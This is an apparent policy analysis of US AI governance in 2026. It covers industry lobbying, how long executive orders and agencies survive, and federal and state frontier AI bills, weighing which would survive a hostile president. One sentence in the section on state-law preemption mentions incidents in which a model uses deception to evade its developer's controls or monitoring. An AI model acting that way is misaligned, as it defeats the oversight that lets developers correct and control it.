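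The results are weak evidence about voters' views on AI policy. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, but it was a bad election for Republicans generally. However, Graham's opponent used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though this count does not separate the two industries.

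Such spending can influence legislation even when it doesn't win elections. A member of Congress who saw $8.1 million spent to defeat Bores may hesitate to write a similar bill, and that effect would not show up in election results.

### Where the industry disagreed or lost

Companies often lobbied against one another. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. OpenAI supported the May 2026 order that Sacks opposed. OpenAI's president was also funding a campaign to override state AI laws while the company pushed for new state regulations, with the White House's approval, according to Semafor. Some AI company will have asked for whatever the government decides on such questions, so a match between a request and a decision is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

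Officials also made decisions that the affected companies did not want. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, at least for a few months, and tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of 2026, yet the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Commerce forced the company's best models offline.

Anthropic's experience suggests that being in trouble can also lead companies to spend more on lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that the company's spending grew sharply during the dispute. Sacks, by contrast, needed only a phone call because the president was inclined to agree with him.

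### Research on capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they regulate instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues studied it in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by reviewing existing research and interviewing 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems officials considered, 13 described direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help identify ways that companies can gain influence, but they record experts' judgements and do not measure how often companies succeed.

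Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched House disclosure reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and found more than 3,500 people who had lobbied on the subject in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They represented 774 organisations, according to an analysis by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, reported in Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying*. Both counts include anyone who reported AI as a subject even once, and many of the clients were not AI developers.

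Campaign Legal Center's case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares AI companies' political spending with that of the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. It found that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The organisation campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Its figure includes donors on both sides of the argument over AI regulation, so it is a poor measure of pressure in any one direction.

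None of these methods can show what officials would have done without the lobbying. Comparing drafts from before and after a company's request comes closer, but the government rarely publishes drafts. Outsiders could make that comparison for the June 2026 order only because someone leaked a draft.

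## Which policies outlasted earlier changes of administration

A later president will have to decide whether to keep Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models. Presidents keep most of the orders they inherit. Of roughly 6,500 executive orders signed between 1937 and early 2021, presidents have formally revoked about 1,600, or a quarter. Political scientists have studied which orders, agencies and spending programmes survive.

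### How long executive orders last

The standard study, Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), followed executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013 and estimated what made a revocation more likely in any given year. Her main explanation was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors whose politics are far from their own. She also argued that orders a president signs while the other party holds part of Congress last longer because they tend to be more moderate. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* cites her for a broader count, in which later presidents amended, superseded or revoked about half of all orders.

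Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked her data and found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting them changed her results little, but adding or dropping control variables could turn a positive effect into a negative one. The finding about disagreement between presidents held up best.

They also found that presidents revoked 30% of ordinary orders but only 21% of those with results that are hard to undo, such as selling land or declassifying a secret. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the military had already scrapped most of the equipment, so the police did not get it back.

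Chip exports are the clearest case in AI policy of effects that outlast the policy itself. A later president could ban sales of the H200 to China but could not recover the chips already there. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, ended when his executive order was revoked.

The historical rates probably understate the risk that an AI order will be revoked today. An order used to have about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and a few points more if the other party won. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counted 91 Biden orders that Trump revoked in January and February 2025 alone, more than half of the 162 Biden signed. Lawfare called the first-day batch the most extensive ever in a single order, although Ronald Reagan revoked a larger number, more than 360, at once in 1986. The orders Reagan revoked were obsolete, unlike most of Biden's.

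Thrower's point about Congress does not help explain what happened to the AI orders. Trump and Biden both signed theirs while the other party controlled the House, but only Biden's was revoked. Disagreement between the presidents fits the outcome better, because Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, while Biden had built on Trump's. Three orders are too few to test either explanation.

### Agencies and programmes

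Government agencies close more often than scholars used to think. One well-known study of 421 agencies found only 27 closures over half a century, but it left out every agency that the government created and closed within that period.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. That is 59%, although he gives the figure as 62%. He then estimated what affected the chance that an agency still open at the start of a year would close during it:

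- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.
- The risk rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation.
- It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress.
- Having its own line in the budget, which Lewis used as a rough sign of size, made no clear difference.

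On average, about 4% of the agencies closed each year. Suppose that an agency created by executive action faces that risk under a friendly president. Applying Lewis's first two ratios over eight years gives roughly this:

| How the agency was created | President's party | Risk of closing each year | Chance of surviving eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Same as at its creation | 4% | 72% |
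| Executive action | Different | 6.7% | 57% |
| Statute | Same as at its creation | 2% | 85% |
| Statute | Different | 3.3% | 76% |

In this example, the protection from a statute therefore outweighs the risk from an unfriendly president. But some of that apparent protection may come from the agency's existing broad support, which makes Congress more likely to pass a statute and would help the agency survive even without one.

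The AI Safety Institute had most of the risk factors for closure in January 2025. Biden's officials had created it by executive action, and it faced a Republican president and Congress. Lewis's data can't show how surprising its survival is, because he left out research bodies and offices too small to appear in the manual. He also did not count a change of name as a closure, so by his definition the renamed institute has survived, despite the White House's interventions in 2026.

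*Political Learning from Rare Events* sets out a mathematical model in which politicians close an agency only after they have learned about it, so the institute's risk of closure does not simply fall with age.

Agencies can also outlive their programmes. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed all federal domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured, cut or ended them. It was most likely to do so when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

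This result applies best to AI work that needs money every year, such as the institute's testing or the National AI Research Resource. Elections to Congress can threaten that work, as can a new president. A divided Congress first funded the institute and a Republican one set aside the same amount for fiscal 2026, so its funding has so far survived a change in control of Congress. The study is much less relevant to chip controls, which are not spending programmes.

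### The Cybersecurity Framework

The closest successful precedent for the AI RMF is another voluntary NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. In 2012 the Senate blocked a bill to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from hackers. Business groups had feared that the bill would lead to regulation. In February 2013 Obama instead issued an executive order that gave NIST a year to write a voluntary framework with industry, and NIST published it on the day it was due.

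In December 2014, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which told NIST to keep supporting voluntary, industry-led standards for reducing cyber risks. Trump went further in May 2017 by ordering federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST revised the framework in 2018 under Trump and in 2024 under Biden.

Imagining the history without each step helps to show which one mattered:

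| Step | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Obama's order, 2013 | NIST would probably not have written the framework then. Once NIST had published it, revoking the order would not have withdrawn it. |
| The act of Congress, 2014 | NIST could have continued under its general powers, but a hostile Commerce Secretary could have told it to stop. |
| Trump's order, 2017 | Companies could have used the framework as before. Agencies would have had no presidential order to use it. |

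The 2014 act legally protected the work because it was the only step a president could not undo by signing an order. Nobody has tested that protection, because Trump wanted to extend the framework even though the act did not require him to.

The way NIST wrote the framework helps explain his attitude. Companies helped draft it and did not have to follow it, so they had little reason to lobby against it. This design also made the statute possible, because Congress accepted a voluntary approach two years after the broader bill failed. The framework then gained more support as it was used. In 2018, for example, Ohio gave companies that followed it or a similar standard a legal defence in some lawsuits over data breaches.

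The framework therefore lasted mainly because it was voluntary, and the statute secured its place. But because it was voluntary, it could not require companies to do anything. In 2020, GAO found that most of the agencies overseeing critical industries had no method for determining how widely companies had adopted it.

The AI RMF is in a fairly strong position because it already has a statutory basis and outside users. But the two parties disagree about some of its contents, whereas nobody campaigned against the Cybersecurity Framework's advice on detecting intruders. NIST's duty to maintain a framework can outlast that dispute even if the disputed passages are removed.

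### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to give its members technical advice of their own. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ran it, and over 23 years it produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear waste to medical technology.

In November 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to shrink the government. Cutting Congress's own staff was an easy way to start, and its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Some conservatives also resented OTA's sceptical reports on Reagan's missile defence plans. A few Republicans fought to save the office, but Congress withdrew OTA's operating money and it closed in September 1995.

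Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists in the U.S. Code, though it has no staff, premises or budget. Reopening it would take only an appropriation, but later attempts to fund it have failed. The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of OTA's work and set up a larger team for it in 2019.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a statute and a board balanced between the parties, but the statute did not guarantee it any money. Its main users were members of Congress and their staff, and many of the newly elected members had never worked with it. No industry needed OTA's reports to run its business the way some companies now need NIST's standards.

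The institute could end up in the same position as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Closing it would save almost nothing, since it costs less than half as much as OTA did, even before adjusting for inflation. But OTA's low cost did not protect it, because closing it was valuable mainly as a signal.

### The Department of Education in 2025

A president who cannot abolish an agency can still try to cut much of its staff. Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, and only Congress can close it. In March 2025, Education Secretary Linda McMahon announced layoffs and voluntary departures that would reduce its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. Nine days later, Trump ordered her to prepare the department's closure as far as the law allowed.

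States, school districts and unions sued, arguing that with half its staff the department could not carry out the duties Congress had given it. The government replied that it was only making the department more efficient and that the remaining employees could do what the law required. In May a federal judge in Boston sided with the challengers and ordered the department to take the dismissed workers back.

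On 14 July 2025, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the lawsuit continued. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented. The Court let the layoffs go ahead without deciding whether they were lawful. That can settle the matter in practice, because many employees will have found other jobs before a final judgment.

A small technical body such as the institute is even more vulnerable, because AI companies pay technical specialists far more than the government can. If a president dismissed its specialists and a court restored their posts two years later, the team would probably not return.

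### Can an AI agency be independent of the president?

Congress used to protect some agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had five commissioners, whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

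In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter, the FTC commissioner whom the president had dismissed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who use it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on removing FTC commissioners. The three dissenters objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left unclear how far it applies.

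The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them and takes companies to court. A body that licensed frontier models or blocked their release would probably also use executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will.

The Court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it stopped Trump from removing one of the bank's governors. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

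The position is less clear for weaker bodies:

| Possible AI body | Could Congress protect its leaders from dismissal by the president? |
|---|---|
| A regulator that licenses or blocks models | Almost certainly not |
| A separate testing body that only publishes findings | Unsettled; the Court left room for offices without executive power |
| An institute inside NIST whose director the Commerce Secretary appoints | Unsettled; older cases allowed some limits for such junior officers |
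| An office of Congress, like OTA | Yes, but it could not regulate companies |

An AI agency with more power over companies can therefore have less independence from the president. This may discourage Congress from creating a strong agency. Legislators who worry that a president would use a licensing agency against a disfavoured company can no longer protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. Supporters of the ruling can answer that decisions this important should belong to someone voters can hold responsible.

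A fixed term for the institute's director is now a doubtful safeguard unless the law also limits removal, and a court might strike that limit down. The Congressional Research Service lists other tools available to Congress, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements for commissions, and votes that need support from the minority party. The last two work only for bodies with several leaders, and they can stop an agency from acting at all, which would be a serious drawback when officials have days to respond to a dangerous model.

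Congress can also write procedures that apply under any president. If a statute required the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation, a president could replace the director, but the new director would still have to publish the summaries. The president could still appoint someone who wrote uninformative ones.

### Five sources of durability

The cases point to five separate kinds of protection, each of which can fail while the others hold:

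| Source | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An official ending the work by signature | The statute stays but the money or staff go, as at OTA |
| Money | Slow decline | Congress stops the funding, or officials delay spending it |
| Staff | Loss of the ability to do the work | Layoffs, resignations or better offers from companies |
| Outside users | Repeal that nobody resists | Users find a substitute, or are too few to matter |
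| Support in both parties | An election becoming a reason for repeal | The subject becomes partisan later |

The institute is strongest on the last two because it has partners in industry and Britain and defenders in both parties. It is weak on the other three.

Export controls on chips have a strong legal basis, their own enforcement staff and broad support in Congress. But the statute behind them protects only the power to restrict chips, so the controls have lasted while the rules for particular chips kept changing.

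The easiest way for a president to protect a policy without Congress is to build a base of outside users. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to show how a president's order can strengthen the groups that benefit from it, which weakens opposition to keeping it. Biden's reporting requirement was unlikely to create such groups. Companies bore the cost, and the law kept their answers confidential, so no bank, hospital or researcher came to depend on the information.

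Trump's scheme for testing models could fare better under the next president, although it is also secret. A bank that had come to rely on early access as a trusted partner would have a reason to defend the scheme.

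## Laws that would outlast a president: Congress and the states in late 2026

A president can change the June 2026 testing scheme at any time, and a successor could end it in a day. In late 2026, members of Congress put forward three proposals to regulate frontier models by statute instead. None had become law by early December, and every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. At the state level, California already had a frontier AI law in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

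### Three proposals for a federal regulator

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a model has to pass.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Private "independent verification organisations" would check developers' work, and the government would not set binding safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the new version. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. It counted later modifications towards the total and put companies that spent more on AI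 development into higher tiers, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organisations would do the verification here too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

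The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

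The SAFE draft would also let the institute limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

They also described the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does, which is only partly right. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict a release, and Commerce took Anthropic's models offline, but Trump's June order ruled out using its testing scheme to require a licence.

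### Writing the institute into law

A narrower group of bills would establish the institute by statute. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, went furthest, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, Roll Call reported. A draft from earlier that month, published by the House Science Committee (2026), gave the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would have renamed the institute again. A later committee text gave the Secretary three months to appoint a director with suitable experience.

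Obernolte and Trahan had included similar provisions in the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft from June. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the institute's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the institute, ten times its usual budget, as Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate spending bill.

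When the two legislators turned part of that draft into the July FRONTIER Act, they left the institute out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found that the work had moved to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Congress could therefore create a regulator for frontier AI without giving the institute a basis in statute.

Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the institute track how well AI systems can develop their own successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace such work.

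The annual defence bill would be a natural place for any of these, since Congress used it to pass NIST's AI duties in 2021. But by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add only three AI measures, all of them export bills that do not deal with the institute.

### What a hostile president could stop

If Congress passes one of these proposals and a president who opposes AI regulation then takes office on 20 January 2029, that president would have three ways to weaken the law without asking Congress to repeal it.

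A president cannot cancel a statute by executive order, and the quickest way to weaken one is to tell officials how to use the powers it leaves to their judgement. All three proposals would let the government block a model, but officials could choose never to do so. Courts would rarely intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

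The president could also leave posts empty. The July FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. Requiring confirmation would give senators a say in the choice, but it would not force a president to nominate anyone. H.R. 9363 sets a three-month deadline, which is stronger because a court can enforce a specific duty to act by a certain date. But the three months start when the bill becomes law, so the deadline would not clearly apply if a director left in 2029.

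Withholding money would work slowly but affect almost everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warned that a testing requirement is only as strong as the testing institute's capacity. A president can veto a spending bill or delay spending the money Congress has provided. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid days before the authority to spend it expired.

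The table applies these tests to the main features of each proposal. The final wording could change some answers, especially on who may sue and what happens if the regulator misses a deadline.

| Policy | By signature | By leaving posts empty | By withholding money | Only by a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Use of the power to block models | Government oversight of the private verifiers | The same oversight, but not verification that developers pay for | Developers' duties to have their work verified |
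| MONITOR Act | Strict use of the licensing power | Careful review of applications | Careful review of applications | The need for approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Use of the power to block models or limit their growth | Testing inside companies | Testing inside companies | Developers' liability and statutory duties |
| H.R. 9363, on the institute | The institute's priorities, within its statutory duties | Leadership and much of the testing | Most of the testing | The institute's legal existence and duties |
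| Trump's June 2026 testing scheme | All of it | Government testing | Government testing | Nothing |
| State frontier AI laws | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly, though a president could threaten federal grants | The laws themselves, if Congress overrides them |

The effect of leaving an office unstaffed would depend on the proposal. The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing a model until someone approved it, so an unstaffed office might delay releases across the industry. That would give companies a reason to want the office staffed, unless Congress specified that a model was approved if the office didn't respond. A president hostile to the law would undermine it more effectively by appointing someone who approved every model.

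Under the SAFE draft, the government would have to act to block a release, so an absent evaluator would matter more. The draft's liability rules would be harder for a president to weaken. If injured people or companies can sue a developer themselves, as in most liability law, they do not need a federal official to act first.

Timing is another problem with the SAFE draft. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If Trump signed it after 20 July 2027, they would start under the next president. A hostile administration could then write weak first safety standards or miss the deadlines for them.

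### The votes

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they will need Republican votes to pass an AI law, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end a filibuster. Bipartisan bills can get that many. In September 2026, the Senate voted 74 to 24 to advance a bill on paying college athletes, according to News From The States' *Bill to set rules for college sports clears first procedural vote* (2026).

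Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation, but this would help them little while Trump is president and can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress overrode a veto of the defence bill that gave NIST its AI duties, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But that bill also covered military pay and bases, and members of both parties were used to passing one every year, advantages that a separate AI bill would not have.

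The most plausible routes are therefore a bill Trump is willing to sign or a clause in a larger bill he does not want to veto. The SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor, which makes the first route slightly easier, but one supporter is far short of 60 senators or two-thirds of either house.

Many AI proposals also stalled in Congress in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill on an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators told reporters that none of these was advancing, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The next Congress will have to reintroduce any of these bills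 and take them through committee again.

### State laws that a federal reversal does not touch

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, compares the three:

| Law | Takes effect | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
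| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

A president cannot revoke these state laws, dismiss the officials who enforce them or cut those officials' salaries. The laws also have effects outside their own states, because anyone can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for California. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 would affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

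The state laws overlap partly because legislators learned from the failure of SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency. That made them easier to pass, but they do less than the SAFE draft would. A company can publish a safety framework, report every incident on time and still release a model that federal evaluators would have stopped.

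States can also repeal or replace their own laws, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI Act before the act took effect. Because California, New York and Illinois have separate laws, the other two states' duties would remain if Illinois repealed its audit requirement.

### The order against state laws

Trump tried to limit such laws on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He could not override them himself. Federal law can displace state law, but an executive order alone usually cannot, so the order told officials to look for other ways to put pressure on states:

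- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Commerce had 90 days to identify state laws that it considered "onerous".
- States with such laws could lose access to leftover money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies had to consider similar conditions for other grants.
- White House advisers had to propose a law that would override state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

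The litigation has had less effect than the order's title, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, might imply. The federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but state legislators then replaced the law it challenged. California's SB 53 has stayed in force, and by November New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

The task force could argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the pork came from outside the state. Free speech challenges are a more serious threat to laws that make companies publish documents. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined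 and handled subjects such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a requirement to publish a safety framework is similar, though a state could reply that it is closer to the safety information that other industries must disclose.

The funding conditions also have a weak legal basis, because Congress decides the terms of federal grants. In June 2025, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tried to tie the same broadband programme to a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. When the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills, it noted that Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and declined. A state could make the same argument about the broadband money. The threat may still influence legislators who don't want to risk the money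 during a lawsuit.

Congress has since moved away from overriding state laws, though not in a straight line. In March 2026, after the White House proposed a national framework, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, said she was "committed" to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). The proposals that followed treated the states quite differently:

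| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Override many duties on developers, perhaps including all three frontier laws |
| July 2026 | Original FRONTIER Act | Override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Override state AI laws, alongside a federal duty of care and a power to block models |
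| November and December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE draft | Leave stronger state laws in force |

The July description comes from *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* (Foundation for American Innovation), and the September one comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Supporters of a single national rule are right that developers sell the same model everywhere, and that three sets of definitions and deadlines create work without necessarily making anyone safer. But a national rule can also omit things that state laws cover. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with the California and New York laws. The draft improved on them by counting some incidents before anyone was harmed. Unlike the state laws, however, it did not count cases in which a model used deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

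In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked senators to treat federal standards as a minimum that states could exceed. All three late-2026 proposals do this, which also makes them safer to pass, because state rules would still apply if a later president neglected the federal law.

### The case against making rules last

A president cannot easily undo a statute, which has so far counted in its favour. But a bad law, or a good one that technology makes obsolete, would be just as hard to undo.

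A threshold based on computation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would then take:

- about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027
- about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028
- about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029

By the start of a new presidency, a developer could build an equally capable model with less than 4% of the computation, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover it.

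Congress is slow to correct such numbers. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, it passed a law that let investigators read emails older than 180 days without a warrant, on the theory that people had abandoned them. People now keep emails for decades. Courts and email companies have largely stopped the practice, but the 180-day rule is still in the statute.

A weak law can also keep a better one from passing. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He feared that passing it would use up the political opportunity for stronger rules, because legislators could then tell voters they had dealt with the problem.

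The groups that form around a law can help protect it from repeal, whether the policy is good or poor. If Congress made developers hire private verifiers, those verifiers would probably oppose a later switch to government testing, even if it worked better, because it would threaten their business.

The most serious objection is that under the MONITOR Act, a president in 2029 could not abolish the licensing system but could control the people who ran it. An administration that wanted to punish a company could delay its licence, and would have clearer authority than Lutnick had when he restricted Anthropic's models. Critics of AI regulation can also argue that voters should be able to change policy by changing presidents, particularly on a subject that experts understand poorly.

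These objections are strong against a fixed technical threshold or a broad licensing power, but much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents. Such a duty does not depend on predicting what models will be able to do, and it gives officials few ways to punish a company they dislike.

### Ways to keep a lasting law up to date

One answer is a sunset date, on which a law expires unless Congress renews it. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. It also gave the Defense Production Act an expiry date and has renewed it dozens of times since 1950. A sunset forces legislators to reconsider an old law, but it also gives a president who opposes the law much more power. The president needs a majority in both houses, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to repeal a permanent law, but can end a temporary one by vetoing its renewal if just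 34 senators or 146 representatives uphold the veto. A later sunset date would reduce this risk but leave a bad law in place for longer.

Congress could instead let an agency update the threshold. Jacobs described the SAFE draft as "built to adapt as the technology changes". But a hostile administration could also use that flexibility to weaken the law, for example by raising a threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^30, which would exempt every model. The Administrative Procedure Act would slow this, because officials would need good reasons for exempting models that the government had considered dangerous a year earlier. Congress could also let the agency lower the threshold freely but require it to publish a safety finding before raising it.

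Private verifiers are another way to keep up. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Trahan's office made a similar case in *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), calling private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers could also keep working if a president dismissed the regulator's staff. But a verifier hired by a developer has a reason to please its client, and somebody has to check the verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent.

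Reporting requirements are the most likely to remain useful as AI changes, because a broadly written one can cover new kinds of accidents caused by models without an amendment. A hostile administration could leave the reports unread, so the law should also require companies or the agency to publish whatever is safe to disclose. The state laws already require this for safety frameworks.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a broader strategy it calls "radical optionality". As long as the risks are uncertain, governments would avoid committing to detailed rules but invest heavily in being able to act later. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire technical staff and prepare legal powers for an emergency. Much of the case against durable laws doesn't apply to this strategy, because it involves few rules that could become obsolete.

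The strategy's weakness is that a president can neglect the government's ability to act more easily than a legal duty on companies. Staff can leave within months, and an emergency power is useless if its holder is unwilling to use it. It also assumes that the government will recognise the danger in time, which is uncertain if models improve faster than officials can test them. The strategy's most durable parts are the reporting and whistleblower rules, which apply to companies directly.

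In line with this approach, Charlie Bullock, who works at the institute, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. If Congress is likely to get some of its first AI law wrong, it makes sense to let the states keep their own laws.
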